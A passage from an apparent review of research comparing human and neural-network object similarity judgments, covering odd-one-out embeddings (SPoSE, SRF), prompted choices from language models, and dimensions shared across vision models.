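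Training data also affected how often networks matched people's choices, though this was clear only after the researchers had fitted a linear transformation to those choices. Ten image-text networks then matched 59.9% to 61.2% of the choices, while the ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet matched at most 56.7%. The image-text networks' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their size made little difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data alone would bring networks up to the 64% that VICE achieves.

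Two older sets of similarity judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, led to the same conclusions about objectives, data and design. These conclusions are therefore unlikely to be specific to the odd-one-out task.

### What later work found

Later results also suggest that the training objective matters. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained to sort images into just eight classes, derived from CLIP, matched the human similarity matrix better than every pretrained network in the comparison. One possible explanation is that ordinary ImageNet training gives a network no reason to place a banana nearer to bread than to a taxi, whereas training on broad classes might.

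But a similarity matrix over 1,854 varied objects largely reflects broad distinctions, such as that between animals and tools, so a network can match it well without the finer dimensions that separate one animal from another. Some of the knowledge in the eight classes may also come from the captions CLIP was trained on.

Other recent evidence makes it harder to rank networks on a single scale. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that DINOv2 was the best image network at judging colour similarity but only average on a semantic odd-one-out task, while CLIP was best on the semantic task and unremarkable on colour. In a separate test with silhouettes, SigLIP recognised objects more accurately than people but shared little of their pattern of errors. CLIP's accuracy was close to the human level, and its errors resembled people's almost as closely as people's errors resemble one another's.

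The linear transformation is also less reliable than it seemed. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether it can identify which network generated a set of choices. They fitted a transformation for each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices. They then used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices, as random as people's, and fitted new transformations for all 20 networks to those choices. If the method worked, the network that generated the artificial choices should have predicted new ones best.

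The method picked the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but another network often fits better than the true one. The method often wrongly picked a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

Avitan and Golan found that the problem was worst for networks whose similarities the transformation had changed most. Fitting moves every network towards the human similarities and can remove the differences that distinguish the networks. Giving each network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. In a larger set of 30 networks, even identifying the kind of training behind the artificial choices (with labels, without labels or with captions) succeeded only 73.7% of the time. Leaving the activations unchanged makes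 the networks easier to tell apart, but they then predict people's choices much less well.

The 2023 finding about objectives holds despite this criticism, because the differences appeared without any fitting. The finding about training data depends more on the transformation. All ten image-text networks did better than the ResNet-50 classifiers by at least three percentage points, so I still trust the broad contrast, but not a ranking of networks that differ by a fraction of a point.

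*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that transforming a network's activations to agree more with people on the odd-one-out task can make them less useful for other tasks. A transformation chosen only to maximise agreement can discard information that a classifier needs.

### Differences that come from the comparison

VGG-16 was given 13 photographs of each object, while people saw only one, and this difference could affect the matching as well as the raters' labels. The network's embedding may use some dimensions for differences between photographs of the same object, which people never judged. Such dimensions could have no close human match even if people would notice the same differences. Refitting the network's embedding to the photographs that people saw would remove this problem too.

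VGG-16's simulated choices also differ from people's in having no noise, which tends to make the network's weights larger. Doubling every weight in an embedding would produce a similarity matrix that doesn't correlate perfectly with the original one. The overall score of 0.55 may therefore be slightly too low, and the sizes of the jackknife's changes are hard to compare between people and the network.

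Avitan and Golan adjusted the randomness of each network's choices until a simulated answer matched the most popular human-style answer 67.8% of the time, the rate at which one person's answer matches the majority of other people's. Fitting VICE to VGG-16's choices after the same adjustment would show which of its dimensions remain at a human level of noise. The adjustment would not make the noise fall on the same triplets as in people, because a network may score two options almost equally where people clearly favor one.

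The labels are another weak point, since everyone who labeled the dimensions as semantic or visual worked in the laboratory that ran the study. The jackknife uses the same labels, so although its 10 million triplets make the percentages look very precise, they depend on the labels of only 138 dimensions, 68 human and 70 from the network. Relabeling one strong dimension could move a large share of the triplets to another category.

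Mahner and colleagues used text vectors to predict each dimension and looked for the level of accuracy that best separated the dimensions rated semantic from those rated visual. For people and all the networks, that level was 20% to 30% of the variance explained, so the raters seem to have applied about the same standard to human and network dimensions.

However, the researchers removed all the mixed and unclear dimensions before this test, and in the supplement they describe the remaining semantic bias as very similar in people and networks. If so, much of the difference between them may depend on dimensions that the raters called mixed, the hardest category to apply consistently.

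The instructions are a less serious concern. The researchers told one group to focus on the object and another to focus on the whole image. Agreement between the groups was 0.872, which was not significantly below the object group's noise ceiling of 0.874. The image group's ceiling was 0.896. If the ceilings measure how well each experiment would agree with a repetition of itself, the highest expected agreement between the groups is about 0.885, the square root of the product of the two ceilings. The observed agreement is about 98.5% of that, so any effect of the instructions must be small.

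This control changed only where people were supposed to look and did not ask them to judge by appearance. Kim and colleagues found that instructions about appearance, concept or context have a considerable effect. People told to compare only shapes and colours might produce dimensions much closer to VGG-16's. Testing this could show whether the network lacks human dimensions or has most of them with different weights.

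A network's agreement with people also depends on the task. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared networks' human-likeness in learning tasks with their scores on the THINGS odd-one-out task. The two correlated at 0.54 with unchanged activations and at 0.61 after a linear transformation, although the learning tasks used the same images and were based on the odd-one-out judgments. Human-likeness in the learning tasks correlated at 0.35 with agreement on an independent set of similarity judgments. Networks that learned more like people also tended to match people less closely in which parts of an image they used (a correlation of −0.48).

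## Dimensions from language models that answer the task themselves

A chatbot can do the odd-one-out task itself. The experimenter names or shows three objects, asks which is the odd one out, and records the reply. This is a *prompted choice*. The model compares the objects itself, so the experimenter doesn't need to compare its activations, as they would for a simulated choice. Researchers can therefore study commercial models whose activations are not public.

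The model's reply depends not only on how it represents the objects but also on the wording of the question, whether it is allowed to reason before answering, and habits such as favouring the first option. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* shows how large these effects can be. It compares people's choices on 453,642 THINGS triplets with those of Qwen3-VL, a family of open multimodal models, under two prompts. One prompt required the model to reply with a letter immediately, and the other had it reason step by step first.

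| Qwen3-VL version | Agreement with people, immediate answer | Agreement with people, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% |

The largest model's immediate answers were barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. With the same parameters, it agreed with people most often when it could reason first. An embedding fitted to its immediate answers would therefore miss much of the information the model has about objects.

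Even the step-by-step answers probably leave out a good deal. The 8-billion version matched people only about as often as VGG-16's simulated choices did.

### How GPT-3.5 and Gemini did the task

The largest study of prompted choices is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025. The preprint describes 4.7 million choices from each of two models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT and accepts only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Both date from 2023 and are several generations behind current models. Du and colleagues also tried GPT-4, but cost limited them to 2,171 choices, far too few for an embedding.

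Both models judged the same triplets from the full THINGS collection as people did. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one with VGG-16, which used different triplets and more photographs.

GPT-3.5 received the name and a description of each object, with a prompt asking which was the odd one out. Gemini received the three photographs side by side, with instructions close to those given to people: pick the least similar image, focus on the object, and use any strategy. Both models had to answer first and then explain. Because a language model writes its text in order, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Immediate answers like these worked very poorly for Qwen3-VL.

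Du and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.01. At that setting a model nearly always produces its most probable next word, so it should answer the same question the same way each time. But when they repeated 1,000 triplets 25 times each, the most common answer made up only 65.1% of GPT-3.5's replies and 73.8% of Gemini's. The human figure of 67.2% includes disagreement between people, which a single model cannot have. The order of the objects may have changed between repetitions and affected the models' answers. Asking about each triplet in all six orders would show how much position matters.

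### The 66 dimensions of each model

Du and colleagues ran SPoSE 20 times for each model, starting with 100 columns. They removed columns that nearly duplicated others and kept the 66 that recurred most reliably. They chose this number to match the human embedding, so the match is not evidence that the models and people have the same number of dimensions.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
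| Accuracy in predicting the same system's choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted and measured similarities, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Dimensions that correlate strongly with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

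The accuracies in the first row measure how well each embedding predicts the choices of the system it was fitted to, not agreement with people. The GPT-3.5 and Gemini embeddings achieve about 74% of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with 91% for the human one. SPoSE therefore describes people's choices better than the models'. The models' answers contain some regularity that doesn't fit a table of fixed weights, which could include a habit of favouring certain positions.

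According to *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), a Chinese Academy of Sciences news report on the published study, the researchers also compared several models' choices directly with people's and found that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

For the category test, Du and colleagues assigned each of 1,112 objects to the one of 18 categories whose average weights were closest to the object's own. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini on this test, although fewer of its dimensions match human ones. Evidently, an embedding can be good for categorizing objects and still lack many of the properties people use.

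To name each dimension, ten people looked at the 12 photographs with the highest weights on it and suggested labels of one or two words, and the lead authors then settled on a name. Both models have dimensions for animals, food, clothing, weapons and electronics. Some human dimensions are split in the models. Gemini has "vegetable-related" and "insect-related/disgusting" alongside "food-related" and "animal-related", and GPT-3.5 has one dimension for frozen treats and another for hot drinks. A few model dimensions, such as Gemini's "summer-related/lite", have no close human counterpart.

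The clearest difference is in colour. Seven human dimensions are named after a single colour (white, red, black, sand-colored, green, yellow and orange), but none of GPT-3.5's are. Gemini has "colourful" and "plant-related/green" but no dimension for red or black, even though it saw the photographs. If the names describe the dimensions accurately, these models have the opposite of the visual bias found in image classifiers, though no raters sorted the dimensions blind, as they did in Mahner and colleagues' study.

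Du and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5 lacks dimensions of shape, but their list of its dimensions includes "thin/flat-related", "rodlike/elongated" and "spiny/spiky/spiculate". Verbal descriptions apparently convey some shapes. These labels need particular caution, because people chose them by looking at photographs that GPT-3.5 never saw. A dimension that looks "grainy" in pictures could come from descriptions of powders and seeds.

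### The comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues compared the embeddings with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs of scenes. The comparison used 44 photographs that all eight people had seen. Like Contier and colleagues, Du and colleagues estimated each photograph's weights from CLIP's features. They used RSA to compare the similarities between photographs based on these weights with activity in small spheres of brain tissue.

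Gemini's dimensions matched brain activity nearly as well as the human ones. Both did better than GPT-3.5's dimensions and CLIP's features used directly. In most of the brain tissue tested, GPT-3.5's dimensions reached about 85% of the human dimensions' score. The match was strongest in areas that respond to scenes, bodies and faces, including the parahippocampal place area and the fusiform face area.

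Neither language model judged these 44 photographs, however. CLIP supplied the information about them for all three embeddings, so the Gemini and human embeddings may score alike partly because both depend on CLIP. CLIP's features did worse on their own, so the dimensions do add something. They select the features that matter for comparing objects, and Gemini's choices seem to support nearly as good a selection as people's. This analysis can't show whether Gemini processes faces or places as the brain does.

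### Whether a model trained on human text could look any different

One could object that these models were bound to look human, because they learned from text that people wrote, and GPT-3.5 also received a description of every object. Such descriptions can reveal a lot about an object. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, the one for a strawberry is "sweet fleshy red fruit", which states its kind, taste and colour. A model could group a strawberry with a cherry by comparing their descriptions, without knowing much else about either fruit.

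Ramidi and Scharp (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They review evidence, including Du and colleagues' study, that separately trained systems arrange things in similar ways. They argue that this similarity could come from the methods used to make embeddings, from how human brains process information, or from the environments on Earth in which people produced all the data. They offer these as alternatives to some researchers' conclusion that the systems are all discovering the same fundamental structure of reality.

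The category dimensions fit the objection well. The best text-based vectors that Zheng and colleagues tested had already matched SPoSE at assigning objects to categories, so GPT-3.5's dimensions for food and vehicles are unsurprising.

But models trained on human text may not fully match people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which seems to be an earlier version of this work, names the models as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models agreed closely with people in non-sensorimotor domains, but less well in sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5, which the paper links to additional training on images.

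GPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions fits this pattern, even though people often write that tomatoes are red. The model may contain information about an object's colour but give it little weight in the odd-one-out task. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it does this or lacks the information.

So the objection counts strongly against the claim that the models arrived at human-like dimensions independently of people, but it does not explain why some dimensions appear and others don't. Rerunning GPT-3.5 with only the objects' names would at least show how much the descriptions contributed.

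### Which ingredients go with human-like similarities

Differences in size, design and training might explain why some language models match people better than others. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models with publicly available parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters.

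Studdiford and colleagues chose 128 THINGS concepts, such as lion, banjo and car, that vary in size, in familiarity, and in whether they are alive or artificial. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two named items was more similar to a third. Known bounds suggested that a 30-dimensional embedding of 128 items would need about 128 × 30 × log₂ 128 = 26,880 answers. They set aside a fifth of the answers for testing, which left 28,000.

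For each model, they fitted an embedding that places similar concepts close together. They then used the 66-dimensional human embedding as the reference, after finding that 30 dimensions explained over 95% of its variance. A *Procrustes* transformation rotates, scales and shifts the model's embedding to fit the human one as closely as possible, and the score is

*R*² = 1 − (squared error that remains) / (total squared variation in the human embedding)

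A perfect fit scores 1. Because the embedding can rotate freely, the score measures the overall arrangement of the concepts, but it can't show whether a model has a dimension such as "animal-related".

The table gives each ingredient's correlation with the score and its coefficient in a regression that includes all the ingredients. The regression explained 78% of the variance in the scores.

| Ingredient | Correlation alone | Coefficient with the others included |
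|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) | positive | 0.13 |
| Width of the model's internal embeddings | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Width of its feed-forward layers | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Maximum length of input | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | 0.45 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | not significant |
| Training on images | none | −0.102 |

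The abstract also lists larger attention heads among the strongest predictors, but head size was not significant in the regression. Several of the main effects, including that of instruction tuning, appeared again with 213 emotion words.

Instruction tuning had the strongest effect, but it may improve a model's answers more than its representations. The prompt included an instruction to respond only with the name of an item. A model without instruction tuning may not follow it reliably, which would add noise to its embedding and lower its score even if it represents the objects just as well. Consistent with this, the scores correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of how well models follow instructions.

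Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. FastText, a much smaller and older system that assigns each word a fixed vector, scored notably high. It didn't have to answer questions, because Studdiford and colleagues compared its vectors directly with the human embedding. GPT-5.4, by far the newest model mentioned in the study, did worse than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 has less information about things like banjos and lions than those models do. FastText's score also supports the objection to Du and colleagues' study, because it suggests that word-use statistics are enough to produce much of the human arrangement.

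Gemini saw photographs during the task, whereas every model in this study saw only words. Gemini's advantage over GPT-3.5 may therefore come from the photographs rather than from having learned from images, in which case it doesn't conflict with the negative coefficient for image training. That coefficient is also only about twice its standard error, and the study included few multimodal models.

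All these effects are correlations across existing models, which differ in many ways at once. Studdiford and colleagues propose training new models while varying one factor at a time.

### What answers can show about a model's internal organisation

SPoSE returns dimensions for any system whose choices are regular enough. A program that only looked up people's most popular answer to each THINGS triplet would yield dimensions much like the human ones, including "animal-related", although nothing inside it would represent animals as a group. GPT-3.5 is not such a program, since nobody has collected those answers for most of the billion triplets. But prompted choices by themselves show only that a model's answers can be summarised with human-like dimensions.

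Examining the model's internal representations would provide stronger evidence. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) studies the representations that language models form while inferring a concept from context. It reports that these converge on a context-independent structure that predicts human judgments and aligns with brain activity. Human-like structure therefore also appears in measurements that do not rely on odd-one-out answers, although a model can hold information that it does not use to produce a given answer.

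To find out whether a dimension drives the choices, researchers would have to intervene on the model. They could look for a pattern of activations that rises and falls with the weight on "animal-related", remove it, and ask the model about the same triplets again. If the pattern matters, the model should become less likely to group a dog with a parrot when the third object is a hammer, while choices that depend on other properties should stay the same. If removing the pattern damaged all the answers equally, the pattern would be doing something more general than representing animals. Outsiders can't run this experiment on GPT-3.5 or Gemini, but they could run it on open models such as Qwen3-VL.

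### Training a model on the dimension behind each choice

Researchers can also try to train a multimodal model to use the human dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, which shares two authors with Du and colleagues' study, does this with 80,000 human choices. For each triplet, it uses the jackknife to find the human dimension with the largest effect on the choice. A language model then writes a short explanation comparing the three objects on that dimension. The multimodal model trains on the explanation followed by the person's choice, along with about 229,000 examples of other tasks meant to preserve its general abilities.

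After this training, all three sizes of Qwen3-VL agreed with people more often than they had with step-by-step reasoning alone.

| Qwen3-VL version | Before training, step by step | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Two other models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, improved by 2.7 and 1.5 percentage points on a smaller test set. Telling the untrained 4-billion version which dimension to consider reduced its agreement to 49.0%. Some of this loss came from replies that kept listing attributes until they reached the length limit.

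The paper also has controls that change what the model learns from, each on a single model.

| Training material | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Choices only | | 56.2% |
| General step-by-step explanations | 47.6% | |
| Name of the dimension only | 42.8% | |
| Explanations based on the dimension | 56.8% | 59.3% |

The paper concludes that the gains come specifically from the human dimensions. The failure of the general explanations supports this by suggesting that practice at explaining odd-one-out choices is not enough. The result for names alone is less informative because, at 42.8%, it is close to the 41.5% that the same model reached with immediate answers. Training on a single word may just have taught the model to answer without reasoning first. A better control would keep the explanations but base them on a randomly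 chosen dimension.

This control matters because many of the explanations are poor. The model that writes them receives the dimension but not the person's choice, so its argument may favour a different object. In one published example, a person picked a corset as the odd one out from a corset, a piece of bacon and a piggy bank. The model wrote that only the bacon has much to do with food, which would make the bacon the odd one out, but then gave the corset as the answer. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated only 70% of a sample of the explanations as logically valid.

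The way the paper selects the dimension may contribute to this. It chooses the dimension whose removal most changes the probability of the person's choice, whether that change is a decrease or an increase. Suppose a judge picks the tomato as the odd one out in the earlier example of a dog, a lobster and a tomato. Removing "animal" lowers the probability of this choice from 0.26 to 0.05, while removing "red" raises it to 0.57. The second change is larger, so the method would explain the choice by redness (or by food, which ties with it), even though the judge grouped the lobster with the dog. Considering only dimensions that support the choice would avoid this problem.

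The paper argues that even flawed explanations direct the model towards a valid human dimension. That may be true when the dimension supports the choice, but it seems implausible when the dimension counts against the choice.

Training also changed the models' activations. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the similarity structure of the activations moved closer to that of brain activity in four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's answers. However, the published brain maps replace every negative change with a value near zero, on the grounds that these changes were tiny and due to computational noise. These maps can show only improvement, so the original values would be more convincing.

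The effects on other abilities were mixed. Scores rose by 3 to 4 percentage points on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, but fell by up to 3.6 points on MMBench, a broader test. On MMBench's questions about spatial relationships, the smallest model's score fell from 67% to 49%. It is unclear how much of either change comes from the human dimensions, because the trained models were compared with untrained ones and the training also included the 229,000 general examples. The paper also warns that the method can pass on people's biases, since two of the 66 dimensions reflect gender stereotypes.

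All three trained versions of Qwen3-VL, regardless of size, predict 56% to 57% of people's choices, while SPoSE predicts 64.1% from the same 66 dimensions. The training therefore transfers only part of the information in the dimensions. The paper attributes this to using one dimension per triplet and only about 2% of the available choices. It predicts that explanations with several dimensions and more data would raise accuracy.

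## Factorizing similarities directly, and dimensions shared across networks

Researchers can look for dimensions directly in a similarity matrix instead of sampling odd-one-out choices. Mahner and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2026, *similarity-based representation factorization* (SRF), which finds a small set of non-negative dimensions that reproduces the similarities.

### Fitting similarities instead of choices

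Like SPoSE, SRF gives every object a list of weights and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists. SPoSE adjusts the weights to make the judges' choices probable, whereas SRF adjusts them to bring the dot products close to the measured similarities:

loss = ½ × Σ [measured similarity(*i*, *j*) − *x*(*i*) · *x*(*j*)]²

The sum covers every pair with a known similarity, including each object paired with itself. Weights can't be negative, and predicted similarities must stay within the range of the measured ones. SRF has no sparsity penalty, so any zero weights come from the non-negativity constraint. The researcher has to set the number of dimensions before fitting.

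A small invented similarity matrix can be factorized by hand. In this example, we want two dimensions, and nobody has measured the similarity between the lobster and the ladybird.

| | Dog | Lobster | Ladybird | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lobster | 0.8 | 1 | ? | 0.6 |
| Ladybird | 0.6 | ? | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tomato | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The dog and the tomato have a similarity of 0. Without negative weights, nothing can cancel a positive contribution, so these two objects cannot both have a weight above zero on the same dimension. Each must therefore have a nonzero weight on only one dimension, and since each has a similarity of 1 with itself, that weight is 1. The lobster's weight on the dog's dimension then equals its similarity to the dog, 0.8, and its weight on the tomato's dimension is 0.6. The ladybird's weights follow in the same way.

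| | "Animal" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Lobster | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ladybird | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1 |

These weights reproduce every known entry exactly and predict the missing one as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. One dimension would not be enough because, even with the missing entry filled in, the best single column has weights of 0.71 for the dog and the tomato and 0.99 for the other two, which gives the dog and the tomato a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.

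For a real matrix, the program keeps a complete working table of similarities alongside the weights and updates the two in turn. It first changes the weights, one at a time, to bring their dot products closer to the table. It then sets the table's entry for each measured pair to a compromise between the measurement and the current prediction. With the settings that Mahner and colleagues used, a measurement of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.6 give 0.65, ignoring a running correction that gradually forces the table and the predictions to agree. The entry for a missing pair comes from the prediction alone, so missing pairs never pull the weights towards an invented value.

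In simulations with known dimensions, this worked better than filling the gaps first with the median or with values from similar objects. SRF recovered the true dimensions well when each object had only a few of them, and less well when most objects had most dimensions to some degree.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Mahner and colleagues choose the number of dimensions by cross-validation. They hide some of the similarities, fit SRF with each candidate number, and keep the number whose fit best predicts the hidden similarities.

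The small matrix shows why the ordinary version of this test can fail. If we hide the similarity of the lobster and the ladybird, two dimensions predict it perfectly, but so do three or four, because the other entries already determine it. The error falls to zero at two, the true number, and stays there, so we can't use it to choose between two and four.

The same thing happens in large matrices. If a matrix of *n* objects has exactly *r* dimensions and no noise, it is generally enough to know the similarities of *r* of the objects to everything else, which is

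*n* × *r* − *r* × (*r* + 1) / 2

pairs, along with those objects' similarities to themselves. For 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, this comes to 64,260 of the 1.72 million pairs, or 3.7%. Hiding a fifth of the pairs would therefore leave far more than enough to work out the rest.

Mahner and colleagues respond by discarding part of the matrix before cross-validation. They identify broad patterns in the matrix that remain when entries are deleted at random, then find the smallest share of pairs that preserves at least 90% of the strength of those patterns. For the THINGS choices, this share is 65%. They keep enough pairs that, after dividing them into five parts, each fit trains on about 65% of all pairs, and they repeat the division five times. After choosing the number of dimensions, they refit SRF to all the data from 30 random starting points and keep the run most similar to the others.

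They say this keeps the training data below the amount that would determine the hidden entries. By the count above, 65% is still far more than a noise-free matrix would need, so the procedure seems only to reduce the problem. Noise in real data helps, because an embedding with too many dimensions fits noise in the training entries and then predicts the hidden ones worse. In simulations, the procedure found the true number of dimensions more accurately than the scree test and parallel analysis, two common rules that use the eigenvalues of the matrix.

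### Thirty-five dimensions instead of 66

To test SRF on people, Mahner and colleagues converted the 4.7 million THINGS choices into similarities. For each pair of objects, they used

similarity = (times grouped + 1) / (times shown + 2)

A pair that people saw eight times and never grouped gets a score of 0.1, and a pair they grouped four times out of eight gets 0.5. The added constants keep a pair with very few answers from getting an extreme score. SPoSE uses the identity of the third object in each triplet, but this conversion discards it.

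| | SRF | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 35 | 66 |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | 63.97% | 64.12% |
| Share of the possible improvement over guessing | 89.2% | 89.7% |

For the 48 objects with complete data, SRF's predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones, the same as the original SPoSE embedding's.

So predictive accuracy and the overall arrangement of the objects hardly depend on which of these methods one uses, or on knowing the third object in each triplet. This second result suggests that an average over contexts is enough to predict most random triplets. The number of dimensions does depend on the method. SPoSE's 66 dimensions are those left after a sparsity penalty and a cut-off, while SRF's 35 is the number that best predicts held-out similarities when the fit uses only about two thirds of the pairs. Faint dimensions are harder to tell from noise with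 less data, which may be one reason why SRF yields fewer.

This doesn't show that 31 of SPoSE's dimensions are redundant. A property that only ten objects share affects 45 of the 1.72 million pairs, so leaving it out barely increases SRF's error. Such a property would also rarely determine the odd one out in a random triplet. Similarity ratings within categories, which SPoSE predicted better when it had more data, would be a fairer test of what the smaller embedding loses.

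The comparison also can't show whether people's dimensions are non-negative and additive. Both methods assume they are, so both would produce such dimensions even if the assumption were wrong.

### Results for CLIP and for brain recordings

Mahner and colleagues applied the same procedure to several other kinds of data. In the table, reliability measures how well the dimensions agree between fits from different random starts.

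| Data | Items | Dimensions | Variance explained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations for objects | 1,854 | 40 | 88% | 0.94 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, objects | 1,854 | 78 | 98% | 0.91 |
| Human fMRI, one person viewing scenes | 9,841 | 78 | 99% | 0.82 |
| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 61% | 0.96 |
| Human arrangements of pictures | 92 | 2 | 67% | over 0.99 |

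CLIP's dimensions included colours as well as semantic properties such as being alive. The two dimensions for the 92 pictures separated living from non-living things. The low figure for the odd-one-out choices is unsurprising, because each of those similarities comes from only about eight answers and so is noisy.

The number of dimensions for a network also depends on how one measures similarity. For activations that can be negative, such as CLIP's, Mahner and colleagues converted distances into similarities with a radial basis function whose width was 0.4 times the median distance. Two photographs at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.04, and two at half that distance have 0.46. If the width equaled the median distance, two photographs at that distance would have a similarity of 0.61. A wide function makes all the similarities approach 1. A few dimensions can then reproduce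 them easily, but those dimensions vary more between fits. CLIP's 40 dimensions and people's 35 are not directly comparable, because nothing in the human data corresponds to this width.

SRF can also test whether a particular property is represented. In RSA, a researcher correlates a matrix for "animal" with the whole similarity matrix, to which every other property also contributes. With SRF, the researcher looks for a dimension that matches "animal" and tests only that dimension. In simulations, SRF detected the true properties at higher levels of noise than RSA did. The advantage was largest for properties that contribute little to the overall similarities, such as "fluffy" or "orange". However, the simulations favoured SRF because the artificial similarities were sums of non-negative contributions, as the method assumes, and SRF was given the true number of dimensions.

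### Scoring how widely a dimension recurs

One network's embedding can't show whether other networks share its dimensions. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner and colleagues looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. The set contains 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolutions nor attention) and 3 hybrids. Most learned from category labels, some from images alone and some from images with captions. Twenty-five of the 162 were trained for narrow tasks such as estimating depth or removing noise.

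For each model, they computed the similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each object, from the penultimate layer. They then factorized each similarity matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions, using the same squared error as SRF but with no missing entries. They fixed the number at 50 to make the models comparable, rather than estimating it for each one. Repeating the analysis with 10, 30 or 100 dimensions gave nearly the same ranking of the models.

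To score a dimension's *universality*, they compared it with the dimensions of every other model in these steps:

1. Pair the 50 dimensions of the two models so that each is used once and the total agreement is as high as possible. Agreement is the squared cosine between two columns of weights.
2. Shuffle the photographs in the other model 1,000 times and repeat the pairing, to find how much agreement could arise by chance.
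3. Subtract the chance level, taken as the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement still scores 1.
4. Average the results over the other 161 models.

For example, if two matched dimensions have a cosine of 0.8, their agreement is 0.64. With a chance level of 0.10, the corrected score is (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.60. If the dimension scored 0.60, 0.30 and 0 in three other models, its universality across the three would be 0.30.

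The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. For comparison, the median agreement between separate factorizations of the same model was 0.84, so even the most universal dimension differs considerably from one model to another. Universal and model-specific dimensions often occur in the same model, since 80% of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of scores and one in the bottom quarter.

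A dimension can score low even when other models represent the same property. If one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for birds and mammals, the one-to-one pairing will match the animal dimension with only one of the two. Low scores may also come from instability in the factorization. Agreement between fits of the same model was as low as 0.23 for some dimensions, and dimensions that vary this much between fits are unlikely to reappear in the other 161 models.

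### What the shared dimensions look like

Crowd workers looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and decided whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Workers found neither in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, with or without a visual appearance. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at all levels of universality.

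People can therefore interpret most shared dimensions, and these usually represent kinds of objects, such as animals or food. Most model-specific dimensions have no theme that people can recognise, and those that do tend to reflect properties such as colour or texture.

The weights show the same pattern without relying on raters. If a dimension responds to what an object is, its weights should vary between the 1,854 kinds of object and stay similar across the 12 photographs of each kind. For the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between kinds, while for the least universal tenth, about 71% was among photographs of the same kind.

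Having 12 photographs of each object may make raters more likely to call a dimension semantic. Six kinds of object could fill all 64 places that the raters saw, and the raters would probably call such a dimension semantic even if the network had grouped the six by shape. The analysis of variance has the same weakness, because photographs of one kind of object also tend to look alike.

Mahner and colleagues found no single design choice that explains why some models have more universal dimensions than others. Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet was reliably related to universality. Among the narrowly trained networks, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks, though all of them scored low. Some other comparisons are too small to rule out an effect. For example, captions made no significant difference,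 but that test used only nine models and the estimated effect was large.

### Whether newer models share the visual bias

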